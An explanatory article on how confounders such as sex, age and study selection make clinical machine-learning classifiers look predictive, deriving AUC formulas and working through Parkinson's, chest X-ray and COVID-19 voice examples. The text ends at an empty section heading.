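# Confounding in Clinical Machine-Learning Classifiers: How Sex, Age and Other Variables Tied to the Diagnosis Make Features Look Predictive

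## What a clinical classifier is and what a confounder is

A diagnostic classifier is a computer program that uses measurements of a person to estimate whether they have a particular disease. Developers fit a statistical model to data from people already known to be ill or healthy, then test it on other people. Some classifiers use retinal photographs or chest X-rays, and others use voice recordings or the movements of a phone or watch. Confounding can make them look better in a study than they turn out to be in a clinic. The ill and healthy people in a study usually differ in more than the disease, and a classifier that detects one of the other differences can appear to detect the disease.

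The running example is Parkinson's disease, a movement disorder that involves the loss of dopamine-producing cells in the midbrain. Its signs include tremor, stiffness, slowness and a changed walk. A phone's accelerometer measures how sharply the phone speeds up or slows down, so recording a short walk with a phone might help to reveal the disease. *The mPower study, Parkinson disease mobile data collected using ResearchKit* (Bot, Suver and colleagues, 2016) describes a study that gathered such data entirely through an iPhone app. Any adult in the United States who had a recent iPhone and read English could enrol. For the walking test, the app recorded the accelerometer and the gyroscope, which measures rotation, as people took 20 steps straight ahead, turned, and stood still for half a minute. The study relied on participants to report whether a professional had diagnosed them with Parkinson's.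 Of the 6,805 people who filled in the enrolment survey, 1,087 reported a diagnosis and 5,581 reported none.

### Features, label and score

Thirty seconds of walking, recorded at about 100 readings a second, gives some 3,000 numbers for each direction of movement. Developers usually reduce these to a smaller set of numbers called features, written X, such as the average time between steps. Sieberts, Schaff and colleagues (2021) ran a contest on the mPower data, described in *Crowdsourcing digital health measures to predict Parkinson's disease severity*. Some teams computed their features with signal-processing formulas, while the winning team trained a neural network to produce them.

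The label, written Y, is the diagnosis that the classifier has to predict: 1 for patients and 0 for controls, the people in the study without the disease. The classifier is a formula that turns a person's features into one number, the score R, and a higher score means "more likely ill". One of the simplest formulas is logistic regression, which Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, uses to detect eye and chest diseases from the output of large image models. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

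R = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₖxₖ)))

Training is a search for weights that give patients high scores and controls low ones. The search keeps any weight that helps separate the two groups, whether or not it reflects the disease itself.

### AUC

A doctor who wants a yes or no has to choose a threshold and treat every score above it as a positive. Researchers comparing classifiers usually want a measure that does not depend on that choice, and the most common one is the AUC, short for "area under the ROC curve". The ROC curve plots the share of patients above the threshold against the share of controls above it as the threshold moves. The area has a much handier meaning, given in *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*: it is the probability that a randomly chosen patient scores higher than a randomly chosen control. With R₁ for the patient's score and R₀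 for the control's, and a tie counting as half a win,

AUC = P(R₁ > R₀) + ½ P(R₁ = R₀)

Suppose two patients score 0.9 and 0.4, and three controls score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The patient scores higher in five of the six patient-control pairs (all but 0.4 against 0.7), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The AUC depends only on how the scores are ranked. According to *Bayes' theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values*, Hanley and McNeil showed in 1982 that the AUC is equivalent to the Wilcoxon statistic, an older measure based on ranks alone.

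A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1. One that does no better than chance has an AUC of about 0.5, and its measured value varies more in smaller studies. *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2018) uses the standard approximation that, with n₁ patients and n₀ controls, the AUC of such a classifier has variance (n₁ + n₀ + 1)/(12 n₁n₀). The standard deviation is therefore 0.04 with 100 people in each group and 0.09 with 20 in each. In the larger study, an AUC of 0.6 is fairly good evidence that the classifier does better than chance, but in the smaller one it is very weak evidence.

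### Training data and test data

A flexible enough model can reproduce the labels of the people it was trained on, so developers measure the AUC on a separate test set. When a study is too small to spare many people for testing, they use cross-validation. In the five-fold version, they divide the people into five groups, train on four, score the fifth, and repeat until every group has been scored. Each person then has a score from a model that was not trained on their data.

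Training and test sets have to be divided by person, because one person often contributes several recordings or images. Sharma's glaucoma data from the PAPILA collection, for instance, cover 420 eyes but only 210 patients, and Sharma keeps each patient's images on one side of the split. *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2019) shows what happens when a person's recordings fall on both sides. The team took voice recordings from 22 mPower participants, half of them with Parkinson's, and put some of each person's recordings in the training set and some in the test set. They then shuffled the diagnoses among the 22 people at random, which made the labels meaningless, and trained the classifier again. Over many shuffles the AUC centred on 0.95, because the classifier matched each test recording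 to the same person's voice in the training set and returned that person's label. The AUC was no better with the true diagnoses than with the random ones, so there was little or no sign that the classifier had learned anything about Parkinson's.

Keeping all of a person's data on one side of the split solves this problem but does not prevent confounding by sex. If most of the patients in the training groups are men, most in the test group will be too, and a classifier that relies on sex will still perform well there.

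### Sex as a confounder

A confounder, written C, is a variable that affects the features and goes with the label in the study data, so that features and label go together even if the disease leaves no trace in the features. (Rival definitions add conditions, for example about whether the link between C and Y also holds outside the study.) Here is sex against diagnosis in an invented phone study of 200 people:

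| | Patients (Y = 1) | Controls (Y = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Men (C = 1) | 80 | 20 |
| Women (C = 0) | 20 | 80 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

The imbalance is a − b, where a is the share of patients who are men and b is the share of controls who are men. In this table it is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If it were zero, knowing a person's sex would give no information about the diagnosis.

Imbalance varies widely across real studies, and some small ones are almost as lopsided as the invented table. In *Three-dimensional kinematic gait signatures of idiopathic normal pressure hydrocephalus*, a study of a brain disorder that disturbs walking, 18 of the 23 patients and 4 of the 18 controls were men, an imbalance of 0.56. The Parkinson's data in *Detection and Severity Assessment of Parkinson's Disease Through Analyzing Wearable Sensor Data* are much more balanced, with 58 men among 91 patients and 39 among 72 controls,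 an imbalance of 0.10.

The mPower data have the opposite imbalance. In the contest's training set, Sieberts and colleagues count 439 men among 660 patients (67%) and 1,755 men among 2,155 controls (81%), an imbalance of −0.15. A classifier can use a negative imbalance just as easily, by giving women higher scores. Age is a far bigger problem in the same data, because the patients average 61 years and the controls 35.

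An imbalance does harm only if the features reveal sex, and the way people walk does reveal it. Men are on average taller than women, and taller people take longer steps and strike the ground differently. In *Using Wearable Sensors for Sex Classification and Age Estimation from Walking Patterns*, Ruhan, Wahid and colleagues (2025) measured an average interval between steps of 467 milliseconds for males and 433 for females, in 744 people aged 2 to 78. The spread within each sex is about 72 milliseconds, so the two distributions overlap heavily. If both are roughly bell-shaped, a random male has a longer interval than a random female about 63% of the time, which is an AUC of 0.63 for this feature alone. A classifier combining 30 features reached 94% accuracy, but the paper describes its data split in terms of samples rather than people, so part of that accuracy may come from recognising individuals.

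*Learning Human Health and Diseases from 24-hour Wrist Movement* (Wang, McGagh and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence. Its model condenses a full day of wrist movement into 768 numbers, and a linear classifier using those numbers told men from women with an AUC of 0.996 in people held out from training. With only the average and spread of the acceleration as features, the AUC for sex was between 0.54 and 0.64, depending on the cohort. A day of wrist movement contains much more information than 20 steps recorded with a phone, so 0.996 is not an estimate for the phone study. But the gap between the two sets of features suggests that sex will become easier to predict as researchers build better features.

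Chaibub Neto (2018), in *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding in machine learning*, describes the worst case. Suppose a disease is equally common in men and women in the general population, but a study happens to recruit mostly male patients and mostly female controls. Suppose also that the features reflect sex well but the disease not at all. The classifier will do very well in training and testing, because both use the same unbalanced sample, but badly in the target population, the people on whom doctors would use it.

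### Reading a causal diagram

Whether a variable is a confounder depends on what causes what, and researchers draw their assumptions about this as diagrams. Each variable is a point, and an arrow A → B means that A affects B. The Parkinson's example has an arrow Y → X because the disease changes how people walk. The classifier infers in the opposite direction, from the effect to the cause. Larger diagrams combine three small patterns.

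A common cause is a variable that affects two others, as C does in A ← C → B. *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* (Glymour, 2026) gives the example of income, which affects both diet and exercise. People who exercise little may also tend to eat badly, even if neither habit leads to the other, because a low income pushes them towards both. Among people with the same income, the link between diet and exercise that is due to income disappears. Comparing only people who share the same value of a variable is called conditioning on it. Sex is a common cause in Chaibub Neto's diagram because it affects both how people walk and their risk of Parkinson's, which is more common in men.

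In a chain, A affects B through an intermediate variable M (A → M → B). For example, exercise lowers cholesterol, and lower cholesterol reduces the risk of a heart attack. Conditioning on M also removes association between A and B, but here the association reflects a real effect of A on B. A study that compared only people with equal cholesterol would make exercise look less useful than it is. Likewise, if Parkinson's shortens people's steps and shorter steps change the accelerometer reading, comparing only people with equal step length would remove part of the disease signal.

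A common effect, or collider, has two arrows pointing into it, as S does in A → S ← B. Conditioning on a collider creates an association between A and B where there may have been none. Glymour's example comes from the early COVID-19 pandemic, when health workers were tested because of their jobs and other people were mostly tested because they were severely ill. Among those tested, health workers therefore had milder disease, and the job looked protective. Enrolment in a study, written S, can also be a collider. Researchers necessarily condition on it because they have data only on the people who enrolled.

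Epidemiologists call a path between two variables open if it carries a statistical association and closed if it does not. *Adjusting for outcome risk factors in immigrant datasets* describes chains and common causes as initially open, and a path through a collider as closed.

In the phone study, two open paths connect the diagnosis and the walking features. One is the arrow Y → X, the effect of the disease, and the other goes through sex. Both can push patients' scores above controls' scores, and the AUC measures only how often a patient scores higher than a control. A high AUC therefore doesn't show whether the classifier has learned the disease or the sex of the patient.

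It may well have learned some of each. Movement carries information about Parkinson's. When Wang and colleagues added wrist-movement features to a model that already had age, sex, body mass index, ethnic background, smoking and drinking, its AUC for Parkinson's rose by 0.223. But any particular classifier may still not be using that information.

Age raises the same question, and *Where Does EEG Help Wearable Freezing of Gait Detection?* (2026) includes both models that mostly relied on age and models that did not. In one dataset, models that separated people with Parkinson's from people without it reached an AUC of about 0.73, and so did a baseline that used only age. Among pairs of patients and controls of nearly the same age, the baseline fell to chance but the models still reached 0.70 to 0.73, so they had found something other than age. Models using resting EEG, the brain's electrical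 activity recorded while a person sits still, also did about as well as age alone, but among people of similar age their AUC dropped to between 0.52 and 0.61. The groups were small and the figures are rough, but the resting EEG models had mostly learned to tell how old people were.

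## How a feature that only tracks sex comes to predict disease

In the invented phone study, men make up 80 of the 100 patients and 20 of the 100 controls. A classifier that knows only a person's sex can reach an AUC of 0.80 by giving men higher scores than women. This AUC comes from counting patient-control pairs, and the same method gives a formula for any sex imbalance and any sex detector, whatever its accuracy.

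### Sorting the pairs by sex

Suppose the score tracks only sex, meaning that patients and controls of the same sex have the same distribution of scores. In statistical terms, the score R and the diagnosis Y are independent conditional on sex C. Scores can still vary among men, for example with height or recording noise, as long as that variation is unrelated to the disease. Let A be the classifier's AUC for sex, the chance that a random man scores higher than a random woman.

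The phone study has 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs of a patient and a control, of four kinds:

| Patient | Control | Share of pairs | In the phone study | Chance that the patient scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | Man | ab | 16% | ½ |
| Woman | Woman | (1 − a)(1 − b) | 16% | ½ |
| Man | Woman | a(1 − b) | 64% | A |
| Woman | Man | (1 − a)b | 4% | 1 − A |

In a same-sex pair the score is no better than a coin toss. If a male patient faces a female control, the patient wins whenever the man outscores the woman, which happens with probability A. If a female patient faces a male control, the patient wins with probability 1 − A. Weighting each chance by its share gives

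AUC = ½[ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)] + a(1 − b)A + (1 − a)b(1 − A)

The four shares add up to 1, so the bracket equals 1 − a(1 − b) − (1 − a)b. Substituting this and collecting terms,

AUC = ½ + [a(1 − b) − (1 − a)b](A − ½)

The products ab cancel inside the remaining bracket, which leaves

**AUC = ½ + (a − b)(A − ½)**

A perfect sex detector (A = 1) ranks the patient above the control in all of the 64% of pairs where sex gives the right order, half of the 32% where both people are the same sex, and none of the 4% where sex gives the wrong order, so its AUC for the disease is 0.80. A detector with an AUC of 0.9 for sex gets 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.74. Both have an AUC of 0.5 among men and 0.5 among women. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox, and it also occurs outside medicine. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) contains an artificial map on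 which horizontal position predicts the density of points with an AUC of 0.73, but the AUC is 0.47 in one half of the map and 0.50 in the other.

The formula also gives the highest AUC that sex alone can produce. If the feature detects sex perfectly, the AUC is ½ plus half the size of the imbalance. That is 0.78 for the hydrocephalus study in the previous section, which has an imbalance of 0.56, and 0.55 for the wearable-sensor data, which has an imbalance of 0.10. In the mPower contest data, where men are scarcer among the patients, a classifier could reach about 0.57 by scoring women as more likely to have the disease. Sex alone therefore can't explain an AUC of 0.85 in a study with an imbalance of 0.10, though age or something else might.

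Versions of this calculation exist in several literatures. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, proved the general form, in which the four kinds of pair can have any win rates at all:

AUC = ab·AUC(men) + (1 − a)(1 − b)·AUC(women) + a(1 − b)·AUC(male patient, female control) + (1 − a)b·AUC(female patient, male control)

They wanted to use it to audit risk scores for racial bias. For a score predicting violent reoffending, the AUCs within the two racial groups were close, at 0.74 and 0.70, but the AUCs for the two kinds of pair that mix the groups were 0.60 and 0.81. The appendix to *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) gives the same four terms for clinical machine learning.

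### Why training on diagnoses produces a sex detector

So far we have assumed a classifier that detects sex, but developers train the classifier to predict the diagnosis. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) studies an equivalent problem. It starts from two contaminated samples, a "positive" one that contains some negatives and a "negative" one that contains some positives. For a classifier trained to separate the two samples, it derives the AUC formula above in slightly different notation. "Positive" corresponds to male, the contaminated positive sample to the patients, and the contaminated negative sample to the controls.

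Since a − b is fixed within a study, the disease AUC rises linearly with A, so the score that best separates men from women also best separates patients from controls. This helps people with noisy labels, who can still train the classifier they wanted. But in a clinical study, a developer training on disease labels can end up with the best possible sex detector.

A short calculation shows the same thing for a classifier that estimates probabilities. In the phone study 80% of the men are ill and 20% of the women. Let q be the probability, given a person's features, that the person is a man. If the features reveal nothing about the disease except through sex, then

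P(ill | features) = 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q

The best possible estimate of the probability of illness is the estimated probability of being male, rescaled to the range from 0.2 to 0.8. Trained classifiers fall somewhat short of this. Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that common training objectives, including the one used in logistic regression, do not exactly maximise the AUC and can produce a different ranking when the samples are contaminated.

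Even when the features carry some disease signal, sex may be easier to learn. According to *Measuring the effects of confounders in medical supervised classification problems* (Ferrari, Retico and Bacciu, 2019), a classifier goes wrong when the confounder's pattern is easier to identify than the disease's and the confounder is unevenly distributed between the groups. Chest X-rays meet the first condition. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020) reports that neural networks identify sex with an AUC of 0.96. In *Beyond Invariance* (2022), a logistic regression on an image model's output reached 0.973 for sex but only 0.861 for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The images were frontal scans, on which breasts are often visible.

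With 0.973 in the formula, a pure sex detector would match that effusion detector once the imbalance reached about 0.76, which is more than in most studies. But a classifier can use both signals, and with any imbalance, adding sex to what it has learned about the lungs can improve its predictions.

### One feature on its own

Many studies never get as far as a neural network. They test features one at a time, and here too the imbalance leaks through. Say a feature is on average d higher in men than in women and the disease does not affect it. The patients' average is then a mixture of the male and female averages with a share a of men, and the controls' average is a mixture with a share b. Subtracting one from the other,

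average in patients − average in controls = (a − b)d

The interval between steps could seem to predict Parkinson's only because it tracks sex, since the male and female averages in the walking study were about half a standard deviation apart. With the phone study's sex imbalance, the patients' average interval would be about 20 milliseconds longer than the controls', even if Parkinson's did not affect it.

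If d is exactly 0.5 standard deviations, patients and controls differ by 0.3. With 500 people in each group, the standard error of this difference is about √(2/500) = 0.063, or a little more because mixing the sexes widens the spread in each group. The difference is about 4.7 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one that large about three times in a million. A researcher would correctly call the feature highly significant, since the two groups really do differ. With 2,000 people per group, the same difference is more than nine standard errors, but the feature's AUC for the disease is still a modest 0.58.

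Importance rankings, which order a model's features by how much they contribute to its predictions, have the same weakness. For example, one feature might be 0.5 standard deviations higher in patients, while a second, unrelated feature is 1 standard deviation higher in men and has nothing to do with the disease. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, the second feature differs by 0.6 between patients and controls. Linear discriminant analysis, a classic linear classifier, weights each of two uncorrelated features by the difference between the groups divided by the variance within them. The disease feature gets a weight of 0.50 and the sex feature gets 0.6/1.16, or 0.52, so the sex feature ranks higher.

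### A simulation with ten features

Chaibub Neto simulated the situation with ten features at once, using a model simple enough to check against the formula. The computer first draws each person's diagnosis and sex together. Four probabilities describe the draw, with pᵢⱼ standing for P(Y = i, C = j):

p(y, c) = p₁₁^(yc) · p₁₀^(y(1−c)) · p₀₁^((1−y)c) · p₀₀^((1−y)(1−c))

The exponents select one of the four numbers. For a male patient, y = c = 1, so the other three numbers are raised to the power 0 and drop out, leaving p₁₁. The covariance of diagnosis and sex is p₁₁p₀₀ − p₀₁p₁₀. For the phone study that is 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.15, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.6. Whenever half the sample are patients and half are men, the correlation equals a − b. The model doesn't explain why diagnosis and sex are associated, which is the subject of the next section.

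The computer then draws the person's ten features from a normal distribution:

X ~ N₁₀((yβ + cθ)**1**, Σ), where Σᵢⱼ = ρ^|i−j|

Here **1** is a list of ten ones, so every feature shifts by β if the person is ill and by θ if the person is a man. Each feature has a variance of 1 around the resulting mean. Neighbouring features have correlation ρ, and the correlation weakens as features get further apart in the list.

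In one run, Chaibub Neto set θ to 1, β to 0 and the correlation between diagnosis and sex to 0.6. The disease had no effect on any feature, but the classifier's AUC was about 0.75. The classifier did about as well when he shuffled the diagnoses separately among men and among women. A later section covers this test in full.

The formula's ceiling for this imbalance is 0.80, and the shortfall comes from imperfect detection of sex. Ten correlated features contain less information than ten independent ones. For the best weighted sum of them, they are worth k = (10 − 8ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent features, and

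A = Φ(θ√(k/2))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With ρ = 0.5, the ten features are worth four. The AUC for sex is then 0.92 and the AUC for the disease is 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.42 = 0.75, which agrees with the simulation. Chaibub Neto's larger experiments varied ρ from 0.2 to 0.8, and over that range the formula gives disease AUCs between 0.78 and 0.70.

### Adding a real disease effect

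Most diseases worth studying do leave some trace in the features, so the interesting case is a classifier that uses both signals. The short formula no longer applies, because patients and controls of the same sex now differ. The four-term version still does. The table below works it out for Chaibub Neto's model with ρ = 0.5, θ = 1 and the phone study's imbalance, for three sizes of disease effect:

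| Kind of pair | Share | No effect (β = 0) | Weak effect (β = 0.25) | Strong effect (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sex | 32% | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| Male patient, female control | 64% | 0.92 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Female patient, male control | 4% | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| All pairs | 100% | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The weak effect is the most misleading case, because the classifier has learned something about the disease and its AUC of 0.83 looks useful. But when a doctor uses it to compare two men, the AUC is only 0.64. The overall AUC is higher because nearly two thirds of the pairs match a male patient with a female control, and the classifier ranks almost all of those correctly with help from sex.

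Chaibub Neto's other runs are consistent with the same explanation. With a strong disease effect and a correlation of 0.8 between diagnosis and sex, he got an AUC of about 0.98. With the same effects and no correlation, the AUC was above 0.8. For ρ = 0.5, the four terms give 0.98 and 0.84, respectively.

Removing the sex imbalance lowers the overall AUC to 0.84, below the AUC of 0.92 within each sex in both runs. The classifier still gives men higher scores, and in a balanced sample this hurts in as many pairs as it helps, but the loss is larger than the gain. The patient outscores the control in 92% of same-sex pairs. This rises to nearly 100% when the patient is male and the control is female, and falls to 50% when the patient is female and the control is male.

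Biostatisticians described this effect before clinical machine learning became common. Janes, Longton and Pepe (2009), in *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis*, simulated a marker, similar to a blood test result, measured at two study centres. It separated patients from controls equally well at both, but its values were higher at one. When patients made up 83% of the people at that centre and 36% at the other, the ROC curve for the combined data overstated the marker's accuracy, and when they made up 50% at each, the curve understated it.

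Age works the same way. Inácio de Carvalho and Rodríguez-Álvarez (2018), in *Bayesian nonparametric inference for the covariate-adjusted ROC curve*, constructed an example in which a test is equally accurate at every value of a continuous variable. The distributions they chose imply an AUC of 0.72 among people who share a value. In the combined data, the AUC is 0.70 if patients and controls have the same range of values and 0.91 if patients tend to have higher ones. If controls have the higher values, it drops to 0.38, and a test that can detect the disease looks worse than guessing.

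### Why cross-validation does not catch it

The formula depends only on the sex imbalance among the people being scored and the classifier's ability to tell men from women, so it applies whether or not those people were in the training set. In five-fold cross-validation on the phone study, each fifth has on average the same 80% and 20%, so a perfect sex detector gets about 0.80 every time. It would also get about 0.80 on new people recruited in the same way, and in that sense a developer who sees five similar figures may be right to think the result is solid.

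For the same reason, an outside dataset is reassuring only if its sex imbalance differs from the first study's. If a second hospital's Parkinson's patients are also mostly men and its controls mostly women, its data will reproduce the 0.80, however different its phones and doctors are. Whatever skewed the first study may well have skewed the second.

An experiment on the CheXpert collection of chest X-rays shows how much a link between sex and diagnosis can inflate a classifier's measured performance. Müller, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging*, selected training images so that 95% of the patients with pleural effusion were men and 95% of the healthy people were women. In five-fold cross-validation, an ordinary neural network reached an AUC of 0.985. Its AUC fell to 0.805 on test images with no link between sex and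 diagnosis, and to 0.458 on images with the link reversed.

If the network had detected only sex, the last two figures would have been close to 0.50 and 0.05, so it had clearly learned something about effusion as well. The three AUCs also let us estimate how much. If we assume that the network ranks each kind of pair equally well in all three sets, which is only roughly true, the four-term formula (with the two same-sex terms merged) becomes three equations with three unknowns. Solving them gives an AUC of about 0.91 for same-sex pairs, 0.99 for a male patient against a healthy woman, and 0.41 for a female patient against a healthy man. So although the network was quite good at detecting effusion, it would still have ranked a woman with effusion below a healthy man about 59% of the time.

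A classifier can use a cue that people can't see. People can hardly tell a man's brain scan from a woman's by eye, yet *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (2025) found that classifiers for Alzheimer's disease learned shortcuts when trained on data with an imbalance in sex or race. The study tested different degrees of each imbalance. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label only because of an association in the sample.

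### When the imbalance changes

When the same classifier is used in a clinic, the clinic's sex imbalance replaces the study's in the formula. If the disease is equally common in men and women there, a − b is zero and a sex detector's AUC is 0.5, however well it detects sex. If the imbalance is reversed, with men making up 20% of people with the disease and 80% of those without it, the perfect detector's AUC is 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.20.

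In the phone study, a rule that calls every man ill correctly classifies 80% of the patients and 80% of the controls. If a clinic used the same rule to screen 10,000 people, half of them men, for a disease that affects 1% of each sex, the rule would do no better than a coin flip for each person. It would flag 5,000 people, of whom 50 are ill, and miss the other 50 patients, all of them women.

Many diseases are more common in one sex, so the truth often lies between these cases. Chaibub Neto gives the example of a disease that affects a third of the population and is twice as common in men. If half the population are men, they make up 67% of those with the disease and 42% of those without it. The perfect sex detector would have an AUC of 0.625 in this population. Whether a classifier should get any credit for that is a separate question, but it is lower than the 0.80 someone might expect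 from the phone study.

Experiments with real images also show large drops in performance, mostly from deliberately extreme imbalances. With both sex and age tied to pleural effusion in the training data, most of the methods compared in *MIMM-X* (2025) had an accuracy near 50% once the links were reversed. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* describes a classifier for congestive heart failure whose training images were skewed towards older patients. Standard training gave an AUC of 0.66 in a test of generalisation, while a different training procedure on the same skewed data reached 0.84, so the disease was evidently detectable.

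A change in the mix of people can also alter which of two classifiers has the higher AUC. Suppose the first ranks every patient above every control of the same sex, but also scores every man above every woman. It misranks only the pairs with a female patient and a male control, which make up 4% of pairs in the phone study, so its AUC there is 0.96. The second ignores sex and ranks the patient higher in 85% of every kind of pair, so its AUC is 0.85. In a population where half the patients and half the controls are men, the second still has an AUC of 0.85, but the first falls to 0.75 because it misranks 25% of pairs.

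Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, proved that checking groups one at a time cannot rule out such a reversal. They showed that, for any number of groups, one score can beat another within every group, and even in every mixture that leaves out one group, and still lose when all the groups are mixed equally. They also looked for reversals outside medicine by comparing 35 methods for judging when a language model's answers are wrong. In 66 comparisons, one method won on all four question sets but lost on some mixture of them.

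## Causal structures that link the confounder to the label

A sex detector gains the same advantage from an imbalance of 0.6 whatever caused the imbalance, but the cause affects how well it performs in a clinic. Some links between a confounder and a diagnosis come from the disease itself, so they will also appear among a doctor's patients. Others exist only because of how people came to be included in the dataset, and may not appear in the clinic.

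### A common cause

In the Parkinson's example, sex is a common cause of the diagnosis and the walking features (X ← C → Y). Age fits the same diagram, since older people are more likely to have Parkinson's and tend to move more slowly. Epidemiologists call this a backdoor path from the diagnosis to the features because it starts with an arrow pointing into the diagnosis.

A difference in risk between the sexes can produce only a limited imbalance. Suppose half the population are men and a rare disease is r times as common in men. Men then make up r/(r + 1) of the ill and about half of the well, so

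a − b ≈ r/(r + 1) − ½

For a disease twice as common in men, the sex imbalance is 0.17, and a perfect sex detector has an AUC of 0.58. Even if only men got the disease, these figures would be 0.5 and 0.75. The imbalance in the hydrocephalus study exceeds 0.5, at 0.56, so recruitment or chance probably explains part of it. Age alone can produce a larger imbalance than sex can. If a rare disease affects only people over 60, and a quarter of adults are over 60, the imbalance in age group is about 0.75.

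### Selection into the study

In a phone study, people choose whether to take part. Chaibub Neto argues that age (C) affects this choice because younger people tend to be more comfortable with technology, and that illness (Y) affects it because patients are usually more motivated than healthy people. Enrolment (S) is therefore a collider, and because the data cover only people who enrolled, the path X ← C → S ← Y is open.

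The enrolment rates determine how strong the resulting association is. Let p₁₁ be the share of the population who are ill and older, p₁₀ ill and younger, p₀₁ well and older, and p₀₀ well and younger, and let s₁₁, s₁₀, s₀₁ and s₀₀ be the shares of these groups who enrol. The odds ratio p₁₁p₀₀/(p₁₀p₀₁) measures the association between age and illness, and a value of 1 means there is none. Among the people who enrol, the size of each group is proportional to p × s, so

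odds ratio among the enrolled = (p₁₁s₁₁ · p₀₀s₀₀)/(p₁₀s₁₀ · p₀₁s₀₁)

**= population odds ratio × (s₁₁ · s₀₀)/(s₁₀ · s₀₁)**

Here is an invented population in which age and illness are unrelated:

| | Population | Enrolment rate | Enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, ill | 1,000 | 8% | 80 |
| Older, well | 20,000 | 0.5% | 100 |
| Younger, ill | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Younger, well | 20,000 | 5% | 1,000 |

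Among the enrolled, the odds ratio between older age and the disease is (80 × 1,000)/(100 × 100) = 8. Older people make up 44% of the patients and 9% of the controls, so a perfect detector of age group would have an AUC of 0.68 for a disease unrelated to age.

The odds ratio is 8 because illness doubles a younger person's chance of enrolling but multiplies an older person's by 16, and 16/2 is 8. If illness doubled the chance in both age groups, 1% of the older ill people would enrol, and older people would make up 9% of the patients and 9% of the controls. Age and illness would still affect enrolment, by factors of 10 and 2, but effects that multiply create no association between age and illness among participants. For the same reason, a study that recruits most patients and very few healthy people leaves the odds ratio unchanged, as long as the recruitment rate within each of those two groups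 is the same at every age.

Chaibub Neto's two reasons justify the arrows in the diagram, but they don't show that selection caused much of the age gap in the mPower data. That depends on whether illness motivates older people to join more than it motivates younger people. This may well be true, since a healthy 70-year-old has little reason to install a Parkinson's app.

Researchers can also create the association when they choose whose data to use. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, trained neural networks to tell from heart ultrasound videos whether a patient's record listed them as White. When the two groups had the same mix of men and women, the AUC was 0.57. The team then selected patients so that race and sex were linked, for example by making 80% of the White patients men and 80% of the others women. As the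 link approached 100%, the AUC for race approached 0.84, the AUC for sex. The formula AUC = ½ + (a − b)(A − ½), where a and b are the proportions of men in the two groups and A is the AUC for sex, gives the same result, since it reduces to A when a − b = 1.

### Detecting COVID-19 from the voice

The best-documented case of selection comes from research on detecting COVID-19 from the sound of people's coughs, breathing or speech. By July 2022, 93 papers had reported evidence that software could do this, and 44 of them gave performance figures above 0.90. *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening* (Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea for the UK government on 67,842 people, 23,514 of whom had a positive PCR test. Volunteers used their own devices to record themselves coughing, exhaling and reading a sentence aloud.

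The volunteers came from two sources. A survey called REACT tested a random sample of people on England's patient register, whether or not they felt ill. The national Test and Trace service mostly tested people who had reported symptoms, so an infected person without symptoms had little chance of entering the study through it. Coppock and colleagues compare the resulting link between symptoms and infection with the link in an illustrative general population and in a matched test set:

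| | Infected people with symptoms | Uninfected people with symptoms | Odds ratio | AUC of symptoms alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study participants | 96% | 27% | 70 | 0.85 |
| General population | 65% | 20% | 7.4 | 0.73 |
| Matched test set | 93% | 93% | 1 | 0.50 |

Recruitment under the enrolment rule multiplied the odds ratio between symptoms and infection by more than nine. If the figures for the general population are right, symptoms made an infected person about 14 times as likely to be in the study, but an uninfected person only about 1.5 times as likely.

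When the researchers divided the participants into training and test sets at random, their best classifier had an AUC of 0.846, almost exactly what a single yes-or-no question about symptoms would have achieved. They then built the matched test set of 907 infected and 907 uninfected people, with equal numbers of each in every combination of recruitment source, sex, ten-year age band and six symptom variables. On this set, the AUC dropped to 0.619 (95% confidence interval 0.594 to 0.644). Training on matched people as well raised it only to 0.635. This suggests that confounding by symptoms had not kept the classifier from learning a much stronger signal, although the matched training set was also far smaller.

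Bias explains only part of the drop. COVID-19 causes coughs and sore throats, which change the recording, so infection also affects the sound through symptoms. Matching on symptoms closes this path along with the one that recruitment opened. Coppock and colleagues did this deliberately, because people can report a cough without a microphone, and a classifier is useful only if it adds to what they can report. In a simulated general population where 20% of uninfected people had symptoms, the AUC was 0.733 for the recordings, 0.757 for symptoms and demographic data, and 0.787 for everything together, so the recordings added 0.03.

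The remaining AUC of 0.619 may not come from infection either. Coppock and colleagues looked for confounders that they had not measured, such as background noise. In one check, they replaced each infected person's recording with the most similar one from an uninfected person, which should have removed any sound specific to COVID-19. The AUC of a simpler classifier fell from 0.60 to 0.55 instead of to 0.50, the level of chance. They took this as a hint of unmeasured confounding but did not consider the evidence conclusive.

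### Same data, different results in the clinic

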